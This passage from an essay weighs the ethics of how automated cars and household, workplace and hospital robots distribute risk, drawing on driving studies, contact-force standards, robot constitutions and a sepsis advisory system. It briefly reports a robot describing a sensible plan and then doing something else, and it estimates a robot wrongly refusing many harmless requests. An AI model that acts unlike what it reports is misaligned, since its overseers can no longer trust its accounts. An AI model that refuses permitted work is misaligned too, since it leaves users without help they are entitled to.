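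They then added an oncoming vehicle and tested 120 combinations of traffic and instructions, running each 30 times. GPT-4.1 overtook more often when the gap was larger, as a careful driver would. A vehicle waiting behind multiplied the odds of overtaking by 3.8. Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry cut the odds by more than half, which the researchers hadn't expected. A longer wait behind the cyclist had no clear effect.

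The length of the answer mattered even more. In one test with an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds from collision, the model chose to overtake in 93% of runs when its explanation could be any length, and in none when the researchers asked for only a few sentences. The traffic was identical, so the model was responding to the requested length, which has no bearing on whether overtaking is safe.

CARE-Drive took its standard of good driving from earlier interviews by Suryana and colleagues with 18 specialists, 12 from academia and six from industry. Most favoured overtaking, but the scenario they discussed had an empty opposite lane, so their answers don't show that overtaking towards an oncoming car is right. The interviewers also asked mainly what the road users would do, although some specialists added what the car should do. When asked more general questions, several specialists treated obeying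 traffic law as a strict moral minimum, while at least one saw it as a flexible guideline.

### From the simulator to the street

The CARE-Drive researchers also connected GPT-4.1 to a simulated car, using short answers to save time. The car overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind the cyclist when a vehicle was coming. This shows software can turn the model's short answers into manoeuvres. The simulation didn't include the long answers, which took nearly 20 seconds on average in the scene with the oncoming vehicle. On a real road, that vehicle would have passed before the model finished answering.

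Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, also guided a model with values stated in words, and tested it on more traffic. They used a language model to extract 40 keywords from 131 Confucian texts, then reduced these by hand to ten principles, such as benevolence and moderation. A set of 135 example cases showed how to apply the principles on a simulated motorway. In the densest traffic, the car completed 72% of its 30-second runs without a collision. With the same scenes but no principles, it completed 67%, and with general instructions to drive cautiously, 55%.

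These results suggest that stated values can influence driving, although the gap between 72% and 67% is modest. The system is also far from ready for real use, since the car crashed in more than a quarter of half-minute runs and needed about 20 seconds for each decision. Bi and colleagues chose the tradition, screened the principles and revised the examples rather than taking the values from ordinary drivers, so their system resembles a specification written in prose.

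Better scores in simulation would not be enough either. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that excellent results under artificial conditions bring little safety unless someone shows that the tests represent real traffic. For example, a car tuned to recognise standard test dummies could still miss a pedestrian in unusual clothes. The prompt given to GPT-4.1 has a similar limitation, because it included the cyclist's speed and distance, which a car on the street would have to estimate.

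### Whose driving, and whose judgement?

A machine that learns from people has to learn from particular people. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls driving preferences "inherently subjective". In its racing-game experiments, the researchers tried to produce fast, aggressive and timid driving with the same learning method by changing the preference data. A developer can't tell from the method alone which of these styles is appropriate on a street with parked vans.

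Copying what most drivers do could also teach a machine bad habits. Suryana and colleagues cite a study of real traffic in which drivers overtaking a cyclist had, on average, only 3.3 seconds before they would have hit an oncoming vehicle. A network trained to imitate drivers would learn to accept similar gaps. It would also copy the speed at which people pass parked vans, which Graubohm and colleagues found to be much higher than the limit given by their model of hidden pedestrians. Perhaps the drivers are right and the model's limit is too low. Imitation cannot settle this, because it treats the drivers' speed as correct.

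Developers could ask people what a car ought to do instead of copying what drivers do, but people disagree about that too. The Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, asked people around the world whom an automated car should spare when it had to hit somebody. It collected over 40 million decisions, according to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025). *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists the nine factors that varied between scenarios: the potential victims' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they were humans or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were obeying the law, and whether sparing them required the car to act. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes significant differences in the answers by region, culture, religion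 and gender.

Researchers still use the survey to judge machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each language model's nine preferences are from the human average. That average can fail to describe any country. If 80% of people in one country would spare the younger person and 20% in another would, the average across two equal groups is 50%. A developer who trained a car to match the survey would also teach it any preference people had for those of higher social status. Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics would rule that out, however popular the preference was.

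The survey's relevance to real cars has been disputed almost from the start. In 2019, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin argued in *Nature* that it was no basis for policymaking. Burton and colleagues call the underlying puzzle an unhelpful analogy, partly because it leaves out small details on which real decisions depend. But *The Science Fiction Science Method* credits the survey with prompting a public debate that informed policy before driverless cars became widespread. Even if it did, the survey could still be poor training data. The disagreement it found remains useful evidence against the idea that a developer can simply collect what "people" think.

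### Auditing what a machine has learned

Supporters of learning can reply that a learned planner's mistakes can be corrected. An auditor could run the planner past simulated vans thousands of times, with children stepping out at different distances, and measure its speed and how often it hits a child. If it drives too fast, developers can retrain it with more examples of slower driving, or put a separate safety check between the planner and the controls, as the Munich researchers did. Inspecting and correcting the habits of millions of human drivers would be much harder.

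But the auditor needs a standard for "too fast". This is the "no free lunch" effect that Burton and colleagues describe, in which learning moves the semantic gap instead of closing it. If the auditor compares the planner with recorded drivers, the planner will pass even if it has copied their mistakes. If raters decide, somebody has to choose the raters and settle their disagreements. A fixed limit on speed or injuries would avoid both problems, but it would be a safety specification.

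Learning can still greatly reduce how much people have to specify. An auditor might require that, outside a school, the car can stop for anyone who steps out 4 m ahead. The auditor could then leave the car's exact path, braking and position in the lane to the learned planner. People can also judge particular cases before they agree on a general rule, and use those cases to work out the rule.

Burton and colleagues propose a procedure for this, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. People who understand the technology, know city driving and have nothing to gain from the outcome would first judge borderline cases, such as whether a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. Simulations could help find cases where every available action is risky. The group would compare its verdicts with wider moral principles and with what is technically feasible, then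 revise the verdicts or the principles until they fit together. The result would be a set of reference situations for judging the car's behaviour. Burton and colleagues want regulators to oversee the process, and they warn that it needs limits to keep up with the technology.

This procedure uses human judgement, as the learning view recommends, but people also give reasons and can reject common practice. A group might watch a car that has learned from human drivers pass the parked vans at 33 km/h, and decide that saving a few seconds doesn't justify the risk to a child. It might also reject 10 km/h because the street would become too congested, and settle on 18 km/h. The developers would then have a figure for the specification and the group's reasons for it.

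## Does ordinary driving distribute risk, or only emergencies?

A group like this could agree on a speed for the parked vans, but it couldn't meet about every manoeuvre. How much work it would have depends on how often people's claims to safety conflict. If they conflict only when a crash has become unavoidable, developers can confine ethics to a few emergency rules, such as Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, and treat the rest of driving as engineering. If they also conflict when a car overtakes, merges or positions itself in a lane, the whole planner involves ethical choices, which affect people on every journey.

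The dispute is whether ordinary driving, like emergencies, makes one person safer while putting another at more risk. The example of the parked vans doesn't settle this, because the car there could protect the child by slowing down, which delayed its passengers but hardly made them less safe.

### When the car can keep everyone safe

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, think that ordinary driving normally doesn't distribute risk. They imagine a coffee machine whose program turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no views about either group, but its designers still have to prevent the discrimination. Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ethics. Structural ethics covers how people design, sell and run the machines, including whether a manufacturer discloses a car's limitations and whether a company collects data without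 consent. Tactical ethics covers the machine's own decisions when it can't satisfy everyone. If the coffee machine has one dose of sugar left, it needs a rule for choosing between a thirsty customer and a person with dangerously low blood sugar.

Evans and colleagues argue that in regular driving, a car within its operational design domain can satisfy everyone's claim to safety, so structural ethics is enough. On an open motorway, the car only has to protect its occupants. On busier roads, it must also keep longer following distances and pass cyclists more slowly. Tactical ethics is needed when a collision is inevitable, or when a risky manoeuvre puts a passenger's safety in conflict with someone else's.

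Even emergencies might need little ethics. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car facing such a dilemma should brake in a straight line, because braking is always less risky than swerving, given how little the car would know and how tyres grip the road. If Davnall and Evans and colleagues are both right, the car can keep everyone safe in normal driving and should brake in an emergency.

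But Evans and colleagues' own planner uses tactical ethics in normal driving too. An earlier version gave every collision the same penalty, whoever was involved, because they wanted to keep ethical evaluation out of normal decisions. The new version, based on their Ethical Valence Theory, weighs each road user's claim to safety against the passengers' claim. They apply these weights "in all driving situations, normal or in a collision". The car slows down or leaves more room near someone with a strong claim. It would not need to rank claims in normal driving if it could fully satisfy all of them.

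### Risk on an uneventful journey

Noah Goodall also began with crashes. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), a bus veers into an automated car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash only if the bus corrects its course.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, shifted the emphasis from the trolley problem to ordinary driving. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Goodall worried that critics could dismiss the ethics of automated driving by pointing out that drivers almost never face such a choice. He considered where a car positions itself in its lane, how much room it gives a pedestrian and how closely it follows other vehicles. Each of these affects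 the chance of a crash, and when software repeats the same choice, any imbalance in risk eventually leads to a difference in crashes.

He takes two examples from patents. In one, awarded to Google, an automated car has stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving into the next lane would improve the view but might cause a crash. The patented method multiplies the badness of each possible event by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road scores 100,000 and has a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing the camera's current view scores 10 and has a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. If the car plans to turn right at the light, interference with that turn adds a penalty of 50. These numbers are only illustrative, but with this method the car weighs a pedestrian's life against a convenient turn when it decides on an everyday lane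 change.

In the other patent, a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, this would slightly reduce crashes with trucks and expose drivers of small cars to more risk. Goodall objects that nobody asked those drivers to accept it. If small cars are cheaper and mostly belong to people on low incomes, the added risk would also fall on poorer drivers. This resembles the biased coffee machine, although there is no emergency on the road. The patents show that engineers have considered such designs, but not that any car on the road uses them.

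In the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly calls ethical quandaries "ubiquitous" and extreme situations a distraction. One of his examples is a pedestrian crossing, where a city has to balance people's competing interests. Software needs a specific answer for such places and then repeats it on a huge scale. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* takes up his objections to trolley cases, including that they present design as a purely moral problem when societies also need political agreement on the law.

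Braking doesn't resolve everyday driving choices. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated cars distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not their developers intend it. For example, a car that always drives in the exact centre of its lane follows a fixed policy on how much room to leave the road users beside it.

### Two ways to pass a cyclist

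Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist on a two-way road. It can stay near the middle of its lane (position A) or move out towards the oncoming traffic (position B). Position B gives the cyclist more room but puts the passenger at greater risk. The figures below are invented and leave out the risk to people in other vehicles.

| Serious injuries per ten million passes | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
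|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Position B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses A, while one that minimises the highest individual risk chooses B. Over 100 million passes, B would injure 15 fewer cyclists than A but 25 more passengers.

There is another possible reason to prefer B, which is that the passenger benefits from overtaking and the cyclist doesn't. A developer could allow for this by counting an injury to a cyclist as w injuries to a passenger. Position B then has the lower total if

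2.5w + 3.5 < 4w + 1, or w > 5/3.

The car should therefore move out if an injury to the cyclist counts more than about 1.7 times as much as one to the passenger. Better sensors and crash data could improve the four risk estimates, but they can't determine w or which of the two rules to use.

The car could also slow down or wait behind the cyclist. If that made both people much safer, the main drawback would be lost time, as with the vans. But if the car passes, it has to choose a position, and unless one position is safest for both people, moving sideways makes one safer and puts the other at more risk.

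Whether this example refutes Evans and colleagues depends on what a claim to safety entitles someone to. If it entitles them not to be injured, the car satisfies everyone's claim on nearly every pass, since even in position A only one pass in two million causes a serious injury. But the planner has to choose a position without knowing which pass will cause one.

If each person has a claim to a risk below some limit, whoever sets the limit helps determine whether ordinary driving contains a conflict. At a limit of 4 injuries per ten million passes, both positions are acceptable for both people. At 3, position A exposes the cyclist to too much risk and position B does the same to the passenger, so the car would have to find another position, slow down or stay behind. Even at a limit of 4, the car has to choose between A and B, and the cyclist's risk is 60% higher in A than in B.

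### A defence of trolley cases

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) thinks critics have dismissed trolley cases too quickly. He defines a trolley case as a choice between two actions with known consequences, in which the car can't satisfy the interests of everyone affected. Himmelreich had argued that cars will hardly ever face such cases, because a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, and a faster car is unlikely to have enough control. Keeling accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that trolley cases isolate one moral factor at a time. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps explain how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases even though no real gas is ideal.

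Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will kill several pedestrians, but the car could save them by accelerating into him and killing him. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, which suggests that causing harm is morally different from allowing it. A developer who tells a car simply to minimise harm has overlooked that difference, even if the car never faces such a case.

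Goodall also thinks trolley cases are of some use for testing a proposed rule. If a car programmed only to maximise safety must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, so the case exposes a fault in the rule.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had objected that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies using standard decision theory, in which the car chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

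EU(a) = Σ p_i · u(a, i)

Here p_i is the probability of situation i, such as the pedestrian stepping out, and u(a, i) is the moral value of what happens if the car takes action a in that situation. Trolley cases help determine u, which the car needs whether or not the outcome is certain.

This is a good defence of using trolley cases to decide how much each outcome matters. Developers could use one to help set w in the cyclist example, by asking whether a car that must injure either a cyclist or its own passenger should injure the passenger. But the outcomes in a trolley case are certain, so there are no small risks to distribute. If the two injuries count equally and u depends only on who is injured, maximising expected utility always selects A. Someone who prefers B because it gives neither person as high a risk as A gives one of them is objecting to how expected utility adds up the risks,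 and a case without risk can't show whether they are right. Keeling's definition of an outcome is broad enough to include how the car acted, so u could perhaps include a penalty for exposing someone to an unfair risk. Developers would still have to look at cases like the cyclist's to decide how large the penalty should be.

### Counting other people's risk

Invented figures show only that ordinary driving could distribute risk. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when a planner takes account of other people's risk. Most risk-based planners estimate risk only from the automated car's point of view, and Tolksdorf and colleagues say this includes the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues designed to share risk ethically. But risk can differ between two road users. If an automated car overtakes through another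 driver's blind spot, its sensors may show that it has plenty of room, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there. A collision between a car and a truck is also likely to hurt the people in the car more.

They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision. For every other road user, their planner estimates the risk to the automated car and the risk to that road user. The second estimate requires the car to judge how uncertain the other person is about where it will go next. The planner then combines the estimates over its planning period into one of three costs:

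- The egoistic cost, J_e, counts only risks to the automated car.
- The altruistic cost, J_a, counts only risks to other road users.
- The collective cost is their average, (J_e + J_a)/2.

The planner searches for a movement that keeps the chosen cost function low without straying too far from the intended path and speed. It also accounts for lane markings and comfort.

The planner was run in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merged, and 65 based on recordings from an American motorway. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let it pass. Overall, switching from the egoistic to the collective version reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the settings, and increased the automated car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version performed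 worst overall because it put the automated car at significant risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

The collective version hardly slowed the car, which travelled about 52 m on average at T-junctions, almost exactly as far as with the egoistic version. To protect others, the car therefore mainly gave up some of its own safety, which is the kind of conflict that Evans and colleagues reserve for abnormal conditions.

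These results are evidence that a planner can shift risk between people in ordinary traffic, but they don't show how many injuries it would cause or prevent. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and estimated severity from collision energy rather than injury records. A 22% lower risk score also doesn't mean 22% fewer injuries.

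The name "collective" may also make the formula sound fairer than it is. The formula adds up everyone's risks with equal weight, so in the cyclist example a planner using it would choose position A, even though this leaves the cyclist with the largest share of the risk. A planner using the egoistic cost would also choose A, and only one using the altruistic cost would choose B.

### What specialists disagreed about

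The interviews by Suryana and colleagues that supplied CARE-Drive's standard of good driving also concerned crossing double solid lines to pass a cyclist when the opposite lane is empty. The researchers contacted 35 specialists through their own networks and referrals. The 18 who agreed to take part mostly worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The researchers first asked them what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, then showed them a video in which the cyclist was travelling at half the car's speed and the passenger had an important meeting to get to.

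Only one specialist explicitly said that the car should stay behind, and that specialist was also the only one with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. The reasons for staying behind were mainly legality and safety, while those for overtaking also included journey time, comfort, emissions and public acceptance. Specialists cited safety for both options. Some thought staying behind avoided a risky manoeuvre, while others thought that following closely could distress the cyclist or that disrupting traffic could create new risks.

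This supports Himmelreich's claim that mundane driving raises ethical questions, but it is weaker evidence that such driving distributes risk. The researchers collected opinions and didn't measure danger. Because the opposite lane was empty, the car could give the cyclist plenty of room without putting its passenger at much risk, so the conflict was mainly between the law and people's convenience.

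Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from the interviews. The car should always put safety first, and it should normally obey the law. It may depart from the law for good practical reasons, but only if "safety is fully maintained". In setting that condition, they seem to assume, as Evans and colleagues do, that the car can keep everyone safe. If a vehicle were approaching in the opposite lane, giving the cyclist more room could endanger the passenger, and the guidelines don't specify whose safety should come first. One specialist wanted pedestrians and vehicle occupants to receive equal consideration. Both rules in the cyclist example could be defended as giving equal consideration, although they put the car in different positions.

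### Risks too small to measure

To apply either rule on a real road, a developer would need estimates like those in the table, but individual risks in normal driving are so small that they would be very hard to estimate reliably. In his 2014 paper on crashes, Goodall cites a calculation that an automated car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it had fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. That calculation is for a single average over all driving, not for the individual risks a developer would need to estimate.

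Comparing two positions beside a cyclist could take even more data. Suppose the invented figures were correct and a company wanted an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% significance level. For each position, it would need about 230 million passes to show that cyclists were safer in B, about 860 million to show that A had the lower total, and more than 2 billion to show that the cyclist's risk in A exceeded the passenger's risk in B. Even if Waymo's cars had passed a cyclist on every one of their 200 million driverless miles, there would not be enough data for any of these comparisons.

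Developers will therefore have to estimate risk from models or from more frequent events such as near misses, and moderate errors in those estimates could change whether the two rules agree. If the passenger's risk in B were 2.4 instead of 3.5, B would have both the lower total risk and the lower maximum risk, so both rules would choose it. Nobody yet knows how often the rules disagree on real roads.

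Small risks can still add up for people repeatedly exposed to them. On the invented figures, a commuter passed by automated cars 1,000 times a year would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of serious injury each year if every car used position A and a 1 in 4,000 chance if every car used position B.

There is therefore a strong case that ordinary driving distributes risk. A car's position and timing affect who might be hurt, and in the simulations, changing a planner's settings can shift that risk. How much this matters on real roads is still unknown. Evans and colleagues' distinction remains useful, but a car can need tactical ethics long before a crash is unavoidable. A developer who can't tell from the data which position is safer still has to choose one. The developer could reasonably give the cyclist more room, because the cyclist is easier to injure and gains nothing from being overtaken.

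## Do robots in homes, hospitals and workplaces depend on ethics in the same way?

The cyclist example relies partly on features of roads. Road users are supposed to follow the same rule book, and the main danger is a collision. A robot that cooks, lifts patients or stacks shelves has no equivalent rule book, and it can do serious harm without hitting anyone. It also doesn't usually compete with strangers for space, so some of the conflicts found on roads might not arise indoors.

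But workplaces are open environments too. In *Embodied AI in Action*, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), who work in the car, robotics and AI industries, summarise a panel discussion at a congress of the engineering association SAE. They consider it infeasible to list every scenario in advance for vehicles or for robots, which may face cluttered rooms, shifting layouts and people working close by. They also expect small companies to teach one mobile robot several jobs so that it can cover for missing staff. The robot's makers may therefore not know what work it will do or where.

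### Robots that touch people at work

Engineering terms work best for a robot arm that shares a bench with people. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the relevant standards developed. Older ones, including the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, treated safety as preventing harm from faulty hardware and software. Once robots worked outside fences, an arm with no faults could still hurt somebody, so engineers also needed limits on contact. The later ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy a robot may apply to the human body. ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025.

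The contact limits take pain as their threshold. To see how a measurement of pain can become a limit on a robot, suppose researchers press a blunt probe against volunteers' hands, slowly increase the force, and note when each volunteer reports pain. A committee then picks a force from the resulting range as the limit, F_max. An engineer can use it to work out how fast the arm may move. When the arm hits a hand, the flesh compresses roughly like a spring, and at the moment of greatest compression it has absorbed the energy of the collision:

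½·μ·v² = F²/(2k), so v_max = F_max/√(μ·k)

Here v is the speed at which the arm and hand meet, F is the greatest force between them and k is the stiffness of the flesh. The masses of the arm (m_R) and the hand (m_H) combine into μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H). The table uses invented figures of 9 kg for the arm, 1 kg for the hand and 60,000 N/m for the stiffness.

| Force limit | Volunteers who feel pain at or below it | Highest arm speed |
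|---|---|---|
| 80 N | 5% | 0.34 m/s |
| 120 N | 25% | 0.52 m/s |
| 150 N | 50% | 0.65 m/s |

If the hand is trapped against a table, the effective mass μ rises to 9 kg, and the highest speed at which the robot stays within the 120 N limit falls from 0.52 to 0.16 m/s. Pressure needs a separate limit, because a force that is harmless through a padded surface can injure someone through the tip of a screwdriver.

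The committee still has to pick a row. A slower arm spares the more sensitive workers but assembles fewer parts, and the employer gains from a faster arm while the workers are the ones it touches. The choice of volunteers also matters, since a limit measured on healthy adults could be too high for a frail patient or a toddler. A committee could also have chosen a threshold other than pain, such as permitting bruises, which people accept in many jobs, or prohibiting any contact that startles someone.

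These are ethical commitments, but they matter less than the choice of how fast a car should pass the parked vans. People usually feel pain before they are injured, so the threshold includes a safety margin. A worker who is more sensitive than the committee assumed gets an unpleasant knock, whereas a child who steps out closer than a car's developer assumed may die. An employer can also ask workers whether the arm hurts them and slow it down if it does. For this kind of contact, the engineering view is nearly right, because a cautious limit has few drawbacks and gives few people a reason to object.

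### Harm without a collision

Contact limits don't cover what the robot is holding, or what happens after it lets go. A kitchen robot could hand a hot pan to an adult wearing oven gloves, then hold one out to a four-year-old with the same speed, force and distance, without its arm touching either of them.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use this kind of problem to argue that robotics needs a broader idea of safety. By a generalist robot they mean one that takes instructions in ordinary language and can attempt many different tasks. They define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. If x(t) is the state at time t and U is the unsafe set, the requirement is

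x(t) ∉ U for every t.

Much of the mathematics of robot safety requires writing down U, the set of unsafe states. For a robot arm, U might contain every state in which the arm presses on someone with more than 120 N. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater.

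An engineer could enlarge U by adding temperature and age to the state, then forbid the robot from handing anything above 45 °C to a young child. That rule would cover the pan, but not the blueberry or the blanket. It also wouldn't stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen, another of Sinha and colleagues' cases. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints, and extremely difficult to define a state that includes everything relevant.

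Delayed harm adds to the difficulty. A collision hurts someone immediately, but a blanket on a heater may catch fire after the robot has moved to another room. Some hazards depend on earlier events, so a robot that lifts a jar by its lid needs to remember whether somebody loosened it. Robots also can't detect hazards they lack the sensors for, so one with no sense of smell can't tell that milk has gone off before serving it.

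These examples show that safety depends on more than geometry and force, but most of them require knowledge rather than ethical judgement. Almost everyone agrees that a one-year-old should not be given a whole blueberry, and a robot that could recognise blueberries and infants and knew about choking could avoid doing so. Supporters of the engineering view could therefore treat semantic safety as a very large technical problem that robots will handle better as their models of the world improve.

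That reply is weaker when people's interests conflict. Suppose a robot tidying an older woman's flat finds her heart tablets on a low table while her two-year-old grandson is visiting. Moving them to a high shelf protects him from poisoning, but if she can't reach them and misses a dose, she is in danger. A good design would look for a way to protect both, such as returning the tablets when he leaves. If there isn't one, whoever writes the specification has to decide how much risk to her is acceptable for his sake, much as the car's developer has to choose between the cyclist and the passenger.

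Protecting people conflicts with respecting their wishes more prominently in homes than on roads. Suppose there is no grandson, but the woman sometimes takes her tablets twice by mistake. Her son wants the robot to keep them out of reach, and she wants them on the table. She bears nearly all the risk, and adults are normally free to take risks with their own health. A robot that simply minimised the chance of injury would take away her tablets, and perhaps her stepladder and whisky too. The developer has to specify when the robot should obey her, warn her, refuse or call somebody, and better medical knowledge would only partly settle that.

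Sinha and colleagues class conflicts with people's values as misalignment, which they distinguish from context-dependent hazards and deliberate misuse. A robot is misaligned if its user means well but it violates the values of the people affected or of society. The fault can lie in the robot's plan or in how it acts on it, as when it crushes a bag of crisps while picking it up. A robot can also describe a sensible plan and then do something else.

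They also include harms that a table of contact forces doesn't cover. People may feel unsafe around a robot if they can't predict its movements, even if it never hurts anyone. A robot can make an offensive gesture. In 2020, a robot vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet. Sinha and colleagues want safety tests to grade failures by severity, so somebody will have to decide whether a recording like that is worse than a minor burn. On roads, developers can often put off such comparisons because nearly every harm they consider is an injury.

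The proposed safeguards are harder to build than their equivalents for cars. The Munich researchers' software could check any planner's movements because its test was purely geometric. Sinha and colleagues point out that an automatic guard for a generalist robot might need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. The robot could ask a person when it is unsure, but if it asks too often, it will overwhelm people and be of little use.

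### Constitutions for robots

Software might be able to write the rules for a kitchen if people can't list them. In the Google DeepMind study *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) automatically generated robot constitutions, which are sets of rules in ordinary language that guide the AI model controlling a robot. They showed that a robot could use these rules to reject actions that broke them.

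To test the constitutions, they built the ASIMOV Benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They started with images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries, then used text and image generators to produce more situations where safety was at stake. Hospital reports are a sensible source for semantic hazards because they record how ordinary objects hurt people, including in ways that an engineer might never imagine.

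The researchers also developed a process that adds nuance to the rules by amending them automatically. For example, a rule against giving people knives would stop a robot from helping a cook, so an amended rule might allow it to put a knife on the worktop for an adult who is preparing food. The researchers also compared constitutions of different lengths to study the trade-off between general and specific rules. A general rule such as "do not harm people" applies to every situation but rarely determines what the robot should do. A long list of specific rules is easier to apply, but it won't cover every situation the robot meets.

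They then measured how often the model's verdicts on whether a behaviour was desirable and safe matched human judgements. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than no constitution or constitutions written by people. A possible reason is that people often judge a particular case better than they can state a rule for it, as supporters of learning from human judgements also argue.

The model agreed with people in 84.3% of cases and disagreed in nearly one in six, but a single percentage doesn't show which kinds of mistake it made. Suppose a household gives its robot 1,000 instructions a month, ten of them dangerous, and the robot misjudges 15.7% of each kind. It would refuse about 155 harmless instructions and carry out one or two dangerous ones. Owners annoyed by the refusals might try to switch the constitution off. Real error rates could be much lower or higher, because benchmark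 questions concentrate on hazards, while most household requests are routine.

The test also treats human judgements as the correct answers, so the ethical commitments are in the answers as well as the rules. Injury reports show that stepladders hurt people, but not whether a robot should fetch one for a man of eighty who wants to change a light bulb. Some people would want it to refuse, and others would think that insulting. A hospital would have no record of his humiliation at being refused, and would have a record of a woman whose robot hid her tablets only if she fell ill as a result. Adding an exception to a rule also means taking a position on such matters. The software may write the exception, but people's judgements determine whether it counts as an improvement.

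Even a constitution that always gave the right verdict would not make the robot safe. Feng and colleagues warn that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a dangerous movement. For example, a robot told to "put the kettle on the shelf" may lift boiling water above somebody's head. They recommend checking a plan against physical constraints as well as checking its meaning, and using hardware that can block an unsafe command. Scoring written verdicts also doesn't test whether the arm will do what the model has described. Researchers still have a good reason to rely on such tests at this stage, because trying dangerous instructions on real people would be unsafe.

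### When experts disagree about safe treatment

In medicine, testing raises the same difficulty, and experts don't always agree on what the system should do. AI Clinician, the sepsis advisory system that Burton and colleagues describe, has no physical body, but patients can die if its advice is wrong. It covers intensive care patients, roughly one in five of whom die within 90 days. The traditional approach favours fluids over vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, but some evidence suggests that large volumes of fluid increase the risk of death, and doctors still debate the right balance.

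The system learned its policy from past patients' records by reinforcement learning. It uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends one of five levels each of vasopressors and fluid, which gives 25 possible combinations. It uses only the patient's present state, not their history. It generally recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than patients received.

It is hard to tell whether that is an improvement. Ideally, doctors would follow the system's advice for some patients and compare their outcomes with those of patients who received standard care. But bad advice could seriously harm patients, and doctors might be unwilling to follow advice they considered unwise. Researchers have instead used old records to estimate how well patients would have done under the system's advice. To make that comparison, they had to treat doctors as if they, like the system,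 decided only from the recorded present state.

The specification turns "treat and cure the patient" into actions that are likely to lead to states with higher scores, so somebody has to choose the scores. One treatment might give a patient an 80% chance of survival but often leave survivors disabled, while another might give a 75% chance with much less disability. If the score counts only survival, the system will always recommend the first. Some patients would prefer the second, and neither preference is a medical error. Developers could subtract points for disability, but no single deduction would suit every patient.

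A hospital can often deal with this by asking the person who bears the risk, which a car can't do. It could show the patient both estimates and leave the choice to her. Many people with severe sepsis are too ill to answer, so doctors may have to rely on relatives or on wishes recorded earlier. The specification would then need to require the system to present alternatives instead of a single best dose, and to leave time to discuss them.

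Keeping a doctor in charge of an advisory system helps only if the doctor remains willing to disagree with it. Burton and colleagues point out that the system becomes less useful if a busy clinician forms an independent opinion about every recommendation, but is no longer merely advisory if the clinician accepts its recommendations without question. They suggest that a group of people with technical understanding and clinical knowledge of sepsis could decide when such reliance is unacceptable, using reflective equilibrium, the procedure they propose for driving. Those requirements would exclude most patients. However, patients could take part when the finished safety case comes up for acceptance, since Burton and colleagues want as many relevant groups as possible represented at that stage.

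### Treating misalignment as a residual risk

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with robots that keep learning after they leave the factory and may acquire unplanned abilities. Nobody can consult the people affected about everything a robot might learn to do, so the paper proposes that developers stop aiming for the closest possible match with human values.

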